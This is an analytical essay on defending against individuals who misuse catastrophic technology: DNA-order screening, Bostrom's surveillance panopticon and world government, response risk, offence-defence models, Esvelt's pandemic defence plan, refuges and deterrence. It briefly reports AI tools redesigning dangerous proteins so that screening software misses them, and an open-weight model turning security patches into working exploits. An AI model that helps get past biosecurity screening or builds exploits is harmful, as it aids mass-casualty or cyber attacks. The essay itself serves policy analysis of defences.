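Better software can close some gaps. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening programs often missed them. Updated versions of the programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The team tested only on computers and never made the proteins.

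A buyer can also try several companies. If each company independently caught 95 per cent of dangerous orders, someone who tried ten companies would have a 40 per cent chance of getting an order through. Sharing refused orders would help, because the first company to refuse would warn the others.

The law still leaves gaps. A US framework published in 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not cover buyers who pay for their own work. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in December 2025, as part of a wider biotechnology law.

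An obstacle that adds several months of work could deter most would-be attackers, even though a few determined people would probably find a way round it. Righetti estimated that only 8 per cent of those willing to work on an attack for a month would continue for a year. Deterring most attackers offers less protection if one success is enough to kill everyone, because one of the few who persist could still succeed.

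### Limiting what people publish and release

Governments and scientists have also tried to keep dangerous knowledge secret. Szilard persuaded some physicists to withhold work on nuclear fission before the Manhattan Project. American agencies tried and failed to stop the publication and use of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. It later approved revised versions of the papers, and both appeared in 2012. Bostrom thinks the controversy may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have.

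He regards secrecy as a stopgap at best, because a rejected author can try another journal or post the work online, and someone else may rediscover it. He also notes that the public record is biased, since a successful attempt to suppress a discovery might never become known.

The same problem arises with open-weight AI models, which nobody can recall once people have copied them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce such risks, even when they publish the weights. Neither law bans open release outright. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to withdraw a model, but this would do little about copies people have already downloaded.

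A government could instead ban a whole technology. Bostrom thinks stopping technological development in general is hardly realistic. He prefers what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy isn't worth an easier route to a bomb.

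Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, argue that Nick Bostrom gives up on bans too soon. They see no reason why governments should find it easier to adjust the speed of many connected technologies than to prohibit one of them. They cite a 1976 treaty against hostile uses of weather modification, which followed a United States attempt to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. The treaty seems to have curtailed further research. This was a success, but governments gave up little, because weather control had little proven military value. Banning techniques that also produce vaccines would mean giving up far more, and more people would be tempted to break the ban.

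### The high-tech panopticon

Restricting access offers little protection if everyone already has the ingredients, as in Bostrom's story of a nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. The state would then have to catch people preparing to use those ingredients. Bostrom illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's prison design that would let a guard watch any inmate at any time.

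Everyone in this imaginary society wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and may ask the wearer for an explanation, request a better view, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how people might use such a system.

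Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. That would be about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, not an estimate from a working system. He thinks this monitoring could even save money at that price by nearly eliminating many crimes, although this counts only the financial cost.

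The design includes safeguards. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them. Other software and human overseers monitor the officers. Bostrom also suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system can operate, and showing each official only the information needed for a particular decision. A limited version would tag only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". This would be much less intrusive but would miss anyone who had never attracted attention.

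Whether watching everyone would work depends on the weapon. Officers could stop an attack only if the preparations were visible, looked different from permitted activities, and left enough time to intervene. Brewing an illegal pathogen in a kitchen might meet these conditions, but a scientist who misused a pathogen at work would be much harder to spot. If Ivins sent the anthrax letters, for example, most of his preparations would have looked like his normal work.

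Cremer and Kemp find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. In 2014, a federal privacy watchdog reported that it had identified no case involving a threat to the country in which the National Security Agency's collection of phone records made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. But records of who called whom reveal far less than a camera on every neck would, so this failure doesn't show that the panopticon would fail too.

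### Eight million innocent suspects

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose that 800 of the world's eight billion people are planning to use a weapon of mass destruction, and that a test correctly flags 99.9 per cent of them and correctly clears 99.9 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 799 plotters and eight million innocent people, or some 10,000 innocent people for each plotter.

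In the panopticon's second stage, an officer reviews whatever the software flags. If the officer is as accurate as the software and errs independently, only about 8,000 of the eight million innocent people flagged would remain under suspicion, or ten for each real threat. A third check, equally accurate and independent, would leave about eight innocent people under suspicion worldwide.

Each extra check also gives plotters another chance to get through, as the table shows.

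| Checks a suspect must fail | Innocent people still under suspicion | Innocents per real threat | Chance that at least one plotter escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 million | 10,000 | 55% |
| 2 | 8,000 | 10 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.01 | 91% |

For ordinary crime, the second row would be an excellent result, since the police would catch more than 798 of the 800 plotters. Under universal unilateralism, a single missed plotter could destroy humanity, so the last column matters most, and it gets worse with each added check. The authorities could instead investigate anyone who fails either of two checks. The chance of missing any plotter would then fall below 0.1 per cent, but about 16 million innocent people would come under suspicion.

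These figures assume that the checks' errors are unrelated, which is unlikely. The software and the officer might both flag a hobbyist distilling perfume and miss a plotter who has learned to look like a student. If the officer wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the innocent people the software flags and wrongly cleared 10 per cent of the plotters, about 800,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion and some 80 plotters would go free.

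Watching people continuously would give the system many chances to detect a plotter who needs six months, whereas a single test gives it only one. The extra chances wouldn't help if the plotter had found a disguise that works every day. False alarms would also accumulate, and at eight million a day they would reach almost three billion a year.

The harm done by false alarms depends on how the authorities respond. If an officer spent ten minutes on each alarm, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle eight million a day, and most people would suffer nothing worse than an awkward conversation. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Imprisoning everyone flagged by the first check alone would lock up a hundred times that many.

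Bostrom also suggests letting the public do the second check. The system would send an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens and forward it to the authorities if at least ten thought it needed investigation. If each citizen had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent scene, the panel would forward only about 3 per cent of false alarms. If each had a 20 per cent chance of recognising a real threat, it would forward more than 99 per cent of real threats. These rates assume that citizens judge independently, but people who share a prejudice might all suspect the same harmless stranger. Eight million alarms a day would also require 800 million viewings, so everyone alive would have to watch a clip about once every ten days.

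### Why one country's surveillance isn't enough

If a single release could kill billions, every country would have to stop its own citizens from causing one. Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for even one state to refuse, even if its constitution protects privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but says it would put the rest of the world in far greater danger. Other governments would want some way to compel it, so the argument for surveillance leads to an argument for world government.

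A singleton is a world order with one decision-making body at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own rule. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant superpower. Bostrom notes that a superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough to deal with this danger, even if others didn't consider its rule legitimate.

Some scholars had proposed that states become slightly less liberal and monitor their citizens on a large scale. Torres doubted that ordinary states could do this, because the spread of dangerous technology also weakens them. Torres instead proposed a supersingleton, ruled by an AI far more capable than any human and committed to human well-being. People would give up some freedom to the AI in return for safety, under what Torres called a "post-singularity social contract". This would restore the inequality between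 ruler and subject that Hobbes's sovereign needs.

The diagnosis is plausible if the weapons spread first. A state that built its surveillance before they spread might still be strong enough to use it, and states have so far gained at least as much from new surveillance technology as their opponents have. The remedy is much harder to accept. Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that would reliably stay friendly, and Torres lists superintelligent machines among the agents who might destroy humanity. An unfriendly one with the powers of a supersingleton would be the worst possible ruler. Torres has since become a critic of this style of thinking. Cremer and Kemp cite Torres among the philosophers who warn that people preoccupied with existential risk could end up justifying almost any action that seemed to improve humanity's chances.

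### Is world government likely?

Jebari and Adler think some form of world governance will probably emerge without a superintelligence. It could be a centralised world state or a close union of countries like the European Union.

Some realists argued after 1945 that nuclear weapons made national independence too dangerous. James Burnham wrote in 1947 that the world would end up with either a single empire or a ruined civilisation. Alexander Wendt, a constructivist, argues that people and nations want others to recognise them as equals, and that only a world state can guarantee this. He guesses that one will take about 200 years to form. Liberals expect trade, shared institutions and democracy to make war pointless. World trade grew from about 25 per cent of global GDP in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022.

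John Mearsheimer, a realist who disagrees, argues that powerful states use international institutions for their own ends, so other states won't surrender their independence to them. He also thinks that oceans make it too hard for one power to conquer the world. Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans by arguing that drones, satellites and cyber attacks make distance less important, but they leave the point about self-interest to liberal theorists. The trends also look less steady than when liberals made their boldest predictions. Freedom House, which rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, has reported a worldwide decline in these freedoms every year since 2006.

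Timing is a more serious problem. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe this century. If the risk per century stayed the same, the chance of a catastrophe within Wendt's 200 years would be about 31 per cent. Agreement can come too slowly even when everyone sees the danger. Bostrom points out that decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament, although the weapons cost over ten trillion dollars.

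Jebari and Adler's main argument is that world governance would prevent wars and arms races between great powers, and they think mere terrorist attacks are unlikely to threaten human extinction. Against a lone actor, world governance would help mainly by making it easier for governments to share intelligence and enforce common rules, and by removing the rivalry that leads states to develop weapons that could destroy humanity.

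### When the cure is the danger

Measures against a disaster can also cause harm, a danger specialists call response risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses it alongside the hazard, people's exposure and their vulnerability. Cremer and Kemp argue that researchers on existential risk often neglect this risk, and that fear of extinction could justify more extreme measures than any earlier fear has.

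Cremer and Kemp call one version of this the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority and hide what they are doing. They say that mass panic, which politicians often warn of in disasters, is a myth and that panic among elites is the real danger. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for each disaster's size and severity. This may partly be because governments took more powers when they saw things going badly, so the study is weak evidence that the powers caused the extra deaths. The political danger has clearer precedents. The Nazis used the Weimar Republic's emergency powers to help destroy it, and Cremer and Kemp note that fear of a sudden nuclear attack led Americans to let one person order a launch.

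A world government could make such abuse permanent. A dictatorship in one country usually faces rivals abroad, and its citizens can compare their lives with those of people elsewhere. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Such permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe. Surveillance could harm everyday life long before then. Bostrom thinks people who believe they are always on the record may become bland and cautious, and that those with unpopular beliefs would have nowhere to hide.

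Suppose that without the panopticon there were a 5 per cent chance of a weapon destroying humanity this century, and that the panopticon would halve this risk, reducing it by 2.5 percentage points. If building it added a 3 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, and we counted tyranny as equally bad, humanity would be worse off. These numbers are invented, and a slightly more dangerous technology or slightly better safeguards would reverse the result. Bostrom accepts the first half of this calculation when he says that the strength of the case for such a system is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true.

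Bostrom's conclusion is more cautious than many accounts of it. He writes that he says "almost nothing" about the potential downsides because they are well known, and that this doesn't mean they are weak. He claims only to have found one reason for surveillance and global governance, which other reasons might outweigh. He thinks it might be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as better oversight of biotechnology. One critic presented the proposal as a universal remedy in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, then conceded to a reader that this wording was sloppy.

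Cremer and Kemp reply, fairly, that policymakers may not read the qualifications. The article lists real-time worldwide surveillance among its policy implications and says that some scenarios would require it before the dangerous technology exists. An aspiring autocrat could quote that and leave out the qualifications. Cremer and Kemp also object that the military establishments, technology companies and powerful states most likely to create such technologies would often control the surveillance.

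According to Bostrom, a panopticon would take years to build, while a blogger might explain a new weapon to the world within days. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to turn the key. He argues that a careful system built in calm times could forestall a worse one built in a panic. That is possible, but the careful system would also give a frightened government something to seize, and its safeguards would then depend on people willing to enforce them against that government.

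Cremer and Kemp would put such decisions to citizens' assemblies and require the approval of a wide range of ordinary people. They argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes than a few experts, and that voters are unlikely to accept extreme sacrifices based on abstract calculations. Requiring approval could stop a reckless plan before anyone carried it out. It offers less protection afterwards, because a government that can watch every conversation can also find out who is organising to vote it out.

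## Defence, resilience and deterrence

Vetting, surveillance and world government are meant to stop attacks before they begin. Other strategies are meant to ensure that humanity survives the attacks that still happen. For example, a city with clean indoor air might survive a pathogen whose maker the police had missed. If defences like this worked well enough, people could live with dangerous technology without watching everyone who might use it.

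### How the balance shifts

The offence–defence balance is the cost of attacking successfully relative to the cost of defending. Older definitions treat it as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, the ratio is 3:1 at any level of spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, an army can go round a wall that covers half a border, so finishing the wall far more than doubles its value.

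One of their models concerns a software program with *N* undiscovered flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds and repairs *D*. If both search at random, the attacker can expect to hold *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws that the defender has missed. The table shows the results when *N* is ten and both sides search equally hard. Garfinkel and Dafoe count the usable flaws, but the chance of having at least one would matter more if a single flaw were enough to destroy everything, so the table also gives that chance.

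| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When attackers and defenders both put in more effort, the attackers benefit at first because they find gaps, and the defenders benefit later because they close them. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. But if an attack needs only one gap to succeed, defenders gain almost nothing until they have closed nearly all of them.

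The pattern holds only if the defender can cover every point of attack and if fully covering a point stops an attack there. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the first condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before they were dense enough to block every path. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target, then on average two missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and twenty get through when a hundred face a hundred. In that case, more spending by both sides helps the attacker, however much they already spend.

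*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the software result also assumes defenders invest. Defenders who find a flaw must also get the repair to users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

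### Does this hold for pathogens?

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave biological attacks to future work. The answer depends largely on what counts as a point of attack.

If every possible pathogen needs its own vaccine or cure, defenders have little hope of covering them all. Sotos notes in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* that an influenza A virus has about 880 million variants that differ from it by two genetic letters, though only a small fraction would behave differently. Even a full effort against one pathogen may fail, as with HIV, which still has no vaccine. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that a very capable AI model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker one.

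Pathogens enter the body by only a few routes, such as air, contaminated surfaces and bodily fluids, and a defender could plausibly cover them. A good filter, for example, stops airborne particles whatever the pathogen's genes. This makes barriers more promising than medicine against an unknown pathogen.

Sotos gives several reasons for doubting that defence will catch up. Attackers can move on to a new weapon each time somebody counters the old one. If there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, the danger could last a million years. Against a disease, unless people are already vaccinated, someone must also detect the attack, identify the agent, and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. Governments must decide in time to do all this, so an attacker could target the decision-makers.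 And some attacks may have no possible defence, for instance if they exploit a process essential to life.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that pathogens multiply before countermeasures can reach people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

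The endless supply of new pathogens is a strong argument against relying on vaccines but a weak one against filters. Sotos's points about deployment and decisions are harder to answer, because stockpiled masks protect nobody until an official orders their release and lorries deliver them.

### What a 99 per cent defence would buy

In Sotos's formula, a defence that blocks 99 per cent of attempts has the same effect as dividing *P*, each capable actor's yearly chance of ending civilisation, by 100. With his 179,765 actors and a *P* of one in ten million, such a defence raises the median survival time from 39 years to about 3,860.

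This assumes that each attempt has a separate 1 per cent chance of getting through. Suppose instead that the defence works perfectly for 99 years in every hundred and lapses completely for one, perhaps because a government stops paying for it. If attempts come at random, the result is much the same. But if plotters can wait for the lapse, all of a century's attempts may come in that one year. Sotos's figures imply an average of 1.8 attempts per century, which gives an 83 per cent chance of at least one, the same as with no defence.

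The failures of different layers of defence also need to be independent. Three layers that each stop 80 per cent of attacks would together stop 99.2 per cent, but not if a single power cut could disable all three.

A hundredfold improvement adds less time when almost everyone is armed. If all eight billion people had the weapon and *P* were still one in ten million, a 99 per cent defence would extend the median from eight hours to about a month. A median of 1,000 years would require a defence that let through fewer than one attempt in a million.

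How long a defence takes to build also matters. On Sotos's figures for published geneticists, if a defence took ten years to build, there would be a 16 per cent chance of catastrophe before it was finished. Sotos suggests planning around the time it takes for the risk to reach 1 per cent, which is about a seventieth of the median time to catastrophe, or a little under seven months in this case.

### Esvelt's plan: delay

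The most detailed plan for defence against pandemics that individuals might start is *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Judging by training, Esvelt estimates that some 30,000 people with doctorates have the skills to assemble a virus from published instructions, though nobody has tested this. He argues that they don't know which virus would start a new pandemic. No publicly known virus is a credible candidate, because people have immunity to the obvious ones or good ways of treating or containing them.

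Esvelt therefore wants to keep scientists from identifying viruses that could cause a pandemic. He proposes a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, that would forbid the small set of experiments able to do so. Some agencies have funded such research to prevent natural outbreaks, but Esvelt thinks the research would cause a hundred deaths for every life it saved.

Esvelt reasons that nature holds over a hundred times as many pandemic-capable viruses as there are severe natural pandemics in a century, so any one virus has less than a 1 per cent chance of causing a natural pandemic in that time. If publishing a virus's identity created a 1 per cent chance *per year* that someone would release it, the expected number of releases in a century would be one, a hundred times the natural risk. The result depends on that 1 per cent a year, which Esvelt calls conservative but bases mainly on the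 existence of people like Seiichi Endo, Aum Shinrikyo's virologist. At 0.01 per cent a year, the two risks would be about equal and the benefits of the research could decide the matter.

Esvelt thinks some powerful biotechnology favours the defender. In 2013 he thought of using CRISPR to build a gene drive, which spreads an altered gene through a wild species. He told nobody until he was confident that defence had the advantage. A gene drive takes many generations to spread, sequencing reveals it easily, and a second drive can overwrite it. A pandemic virus is dangerous because it has the opposite properties.

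Delay also includes screening DNA orders, which Esvelt thinks could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. He treats these measures as a way to gain time, since secrets eventually get out.

### Esvelt's plan: detect and defend

A pathogen that caused no symptoms for years, as HIV can, might infect most of humanity before doctors noticed. Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and looking for any fragment that is becoming exponentially more common, which requires no prior knowledge of the pathogen. He estimates that covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year, and that a basic system for major air hubs worldwide could cost as little as tens of millions. If infections double every three days, an alarm raised 12 days earlier comes when one sixteenth as many people are infected.

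A warning can't save anyone without a response, and Esvelt doubts that vaccines would come fast enough. Governments have set a target of producing a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus, but the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of Americans in that time.

Esvelt's main defence is protective equipment for the workers who provide food, water, power, healthcare and policing, about a tenth of the US population. If they can keep working, everyone else can stay at home and society can keep functioning. The equipment would be a comfortable respirator with a battery-powered pump that blows filtered air into a mask. Someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious particles, and a good respirator would reduce that to between one and six. He would add germicidal lights inside the device to inactivate the rest. He estimates that a stockpile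 for a seventh of the population would cost less than $300 per person. If that means per worker equipped, the US stockpile would cost about $15 billion.

The other defence is far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 200 to 230 nanometres, which protects people without their having to wear anything. It kills microbes but barely penetrates human skin or eyes. Each dose of one to two millijoules per square centimetre kills about 90 per cent of the remaining pathogens in the air or on a surface, so two doses kill about 99 per cent.

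Esvelt cites a safety limit for skin of 478 millijoules per day. Spread over eight hours, that allows about one millijoule a minute, which would clear a room fairly quickly but do little to protect two people talking face to face. Esvelt would like a millijoule every second, at least while people are speaking. Running lamps at that strength for eight hours would exceed the limit sixtyfold. He thinks further studies may show that this is safe, but none has yet, and when he wrote, nobody had tested how much the light reduces infection among people.

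Lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres in 2022. Esvelt hopes employers will pay, because infectious disease costs the American economy about $2,000 per worker each year. If ten people shared that space, the lamps would cost $1,000 to $2,000 per person a year, so they would have to prevent at least half of those losses to pay for themselves. LEDs could make the lamps cheaper, but Esvelt says suitable ones must first become at least 50 times more efficient.

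*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, a 2023 follow-up by Gopal, Bradshaw, Esvelt and colleagues, again recommends protective equipment and germicidal light, and also calls for rapid research into cures.

Only parts of the plan are in place. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began testing wastewater from some international flights, and SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, has sequenced wastewater from American sites. The US aid agency closed its main virus-hunting project in 2023. But the pandemic agreement that members of the World Health Organization adopted in May 2025 does not ban the experiments Esvelt worries about. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the fastest kind to design. Firms sell far-UVC lamps, but few ordinary buildings have them, and no country is known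 to have bought advanced respirators for all its essential workers.

Esvelt's claim that such measures could make a civilisation "virtually immune" to the misuse of biology goes too far. Respirators and lamps would not protect crops, for example. But to prevent an existential catastrophe, the plan only has to keep enough people alive, with enough working infrastructure, to recover.

### Protection first

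Bostrom's differential technological development aims to produce inventions like these before the weapons they counter. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version called "defensive acceleration" in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He emphasises speeding up defence more than slowing attack, and prefers protections that people can use without a central authority, such as air filters and secure software. He hopes this would avoid both destruction by individuals and domination by whoever controls the surveillance.

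Both proposals require someone to tell protective technology from dangerous technology in advance. Virus hunting looked protective to the agencies that paid for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that work on defensive AI abilities may speed up offensive ones. Lamps and masks are safer choices because it is hard to see how anyone could turn them into weapons of mass destruction.

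### Using the interval before a capability spreads

A defence may still work if it is finished after the weapon is invented but before many people have it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". The first AI model with a dangerous ability is expensive and controlled by its developer, but the cost of matching that ability then falls quickly. Toner compares trying to hold the ability back permanently to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

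She would use the interval to prepare, for instance by stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and helping power companies strengthen their computer security. She also supports modest delays to lengthen the interval. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting access becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* goes further and makes resilience the overarching approach to catastrophic risks.

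Toner admits that the interval may be too short. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI put open-weight models' lag in cyber abilities at four to seven months. That is long enough to install a software update or hand out stockpiled masks, but far too short to design a respirator and build the factories to make it.

Laboratory skills have spread more slowly. According to research Esvelt cites, other laboratories reproduce a typical biotechnology advance from the leading laboratories after one year, undergraduates after five, and high school students after 12 or 13. That would be enough time for most of his plan if governments started when the advance appeared.

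Faster research could shorten the delay before less skilled people can use a new technique. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a tenfold acceleration of technology while people and institutions move at their usual speed. At that pace, the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and the five years before undergraduates could use a new technique would shrink to six months.

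### Refuges and other planets

If every other defence failed, some people might survive in places the disaster didn't reach. Robin Hanson suggested in 2008 that a small group in a well-stocked refuge, such as a mine, could restart humanity. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in a 2015 article that purpose-built refuges would help in only a narrow range of cases, partly because submarine crews and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection.

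Whole islands could serve as larger refuges. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2020) ranked island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic and put Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top. New Zealand kept COVID-19 largely under control until most of its people were vaccinated. But it needed warning to close its border in time, and a population of five million would include some people able to make the weapon. A refuge of a hundred people would have far fewer potential attackers, though it would be more likely to preserve the species than its civilisation.

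Settlement beyond Earth applies the same idea to planets. Sotos says that a civilisation spread over several planets should count as several civilisations, since one attack would be unlikely to destroy them all. Without resettlement of dead planets, the gain would be limited. If each planet had a median survival time of 39 years, the median time until all had fallen would be 68 years with two planets and about 150 with ten. A defence that stopped 99 per cent of attacks on Earth alone would extend survival far more. Resettlement would improve the figures for several planets, but regular traffic between them could also carry a pathogen.

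Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would create new threats. A society able to steer asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Colonies might come to see Earth as an enemy, and no common government would be close enough to restrain either side. This objection is strongest against large settlements with heavy industry in space. A small outpost would pose little danger to Earth, but it would depend on Earth for supplies for a long time, which makes it a poor refuge.

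### Whom deterrence can still reach

Threats of punishment can't deter a person who hopes to die along with everyone else. Esvelt calls people who want pandemic weapons in order to use them "zealots", and thinks the only way to deter them is to convince them that any attack they could make will fail. Governments can advertise their defences for this purpose, as the United States has done with its smallpox vaccine. A zealot might then switch to another weapon, which would still be a gain if that weapon killed fewer people.

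Most people around a zealot want to live, so they may be deterred even if he can't be. According to Esvelt, deterrence can work on states and, to some extent, on extremists who want a weapon for blackmail. Suppliers usually want money, and they can be prosecuted. In 2005, a Dutch court jailed the businessman Frans van Anraat for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals that it used to make poison gas. Accomplices may fear prison, or lose their nerve when they understand the plan, so governments can offer them leniency and protection if they come forward. These measures won't stop a lone actor who buys ordinary supplies and tells nobody. But he has to involve someone else for any part of the weapon he can't make himself, and the law can reach that person.

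Sponsors are easier to deter if they expect to be caught. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press examined a decade of terrorist attacks on the United States and its major allies. Investigators had identified those responsible for 97 per cent of the attacks that killed at least ten people. Few countries sponsor terrorism, so tracing the group would usually lead to the sponsor. Libya, for example, handed over two suspects in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing after years of sanctions.

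Biological attacks are harder to trace. Symptoms may appear days or weeks after a release, in several countries at once. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect for the anthrax letters. Esvelt recommends investing in genetic attribution, which searches a pathogen's genome for signs of who designed or made it. He warns against promising automatic retaliation, because a zealot could fake the evidence and start a war between two nations.

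Governments can also punish states that shelter attackers, as the United States did when it overthrew the Taliban in 2001 after they refused to surrender Osama bin Laden. The threat of such punishment can persuade a government to act against people it shelters, if it is able to. The threat doesn't help when the government doesn't know the attackers exist, and punishing that government would only teach others to conceal what happens on their territory.

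Some people make catastrophe easier without intending harm. Esvelt proposes making institutions liable if work they publish leads to a disaster that kills, say, ten million people, even if someone else misused the work. Institutions would have to carry insurance, so professional analysts would price the risk before the research began. No insurer could pay for a major pandemic, so he would cap the cover at a large share of the insurer's assets. He thinks this would preserve most of the benefit.

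The cap may weaken the incentive more than he acknowledges. Suppose a project has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing 20 million deaths, and we value each life at $1 million. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, and a premium that high would stop almost any project. If the insurer's liability ends at $10 billion, the fair premium is only $1 million a year, which a rich laboratory might pay.
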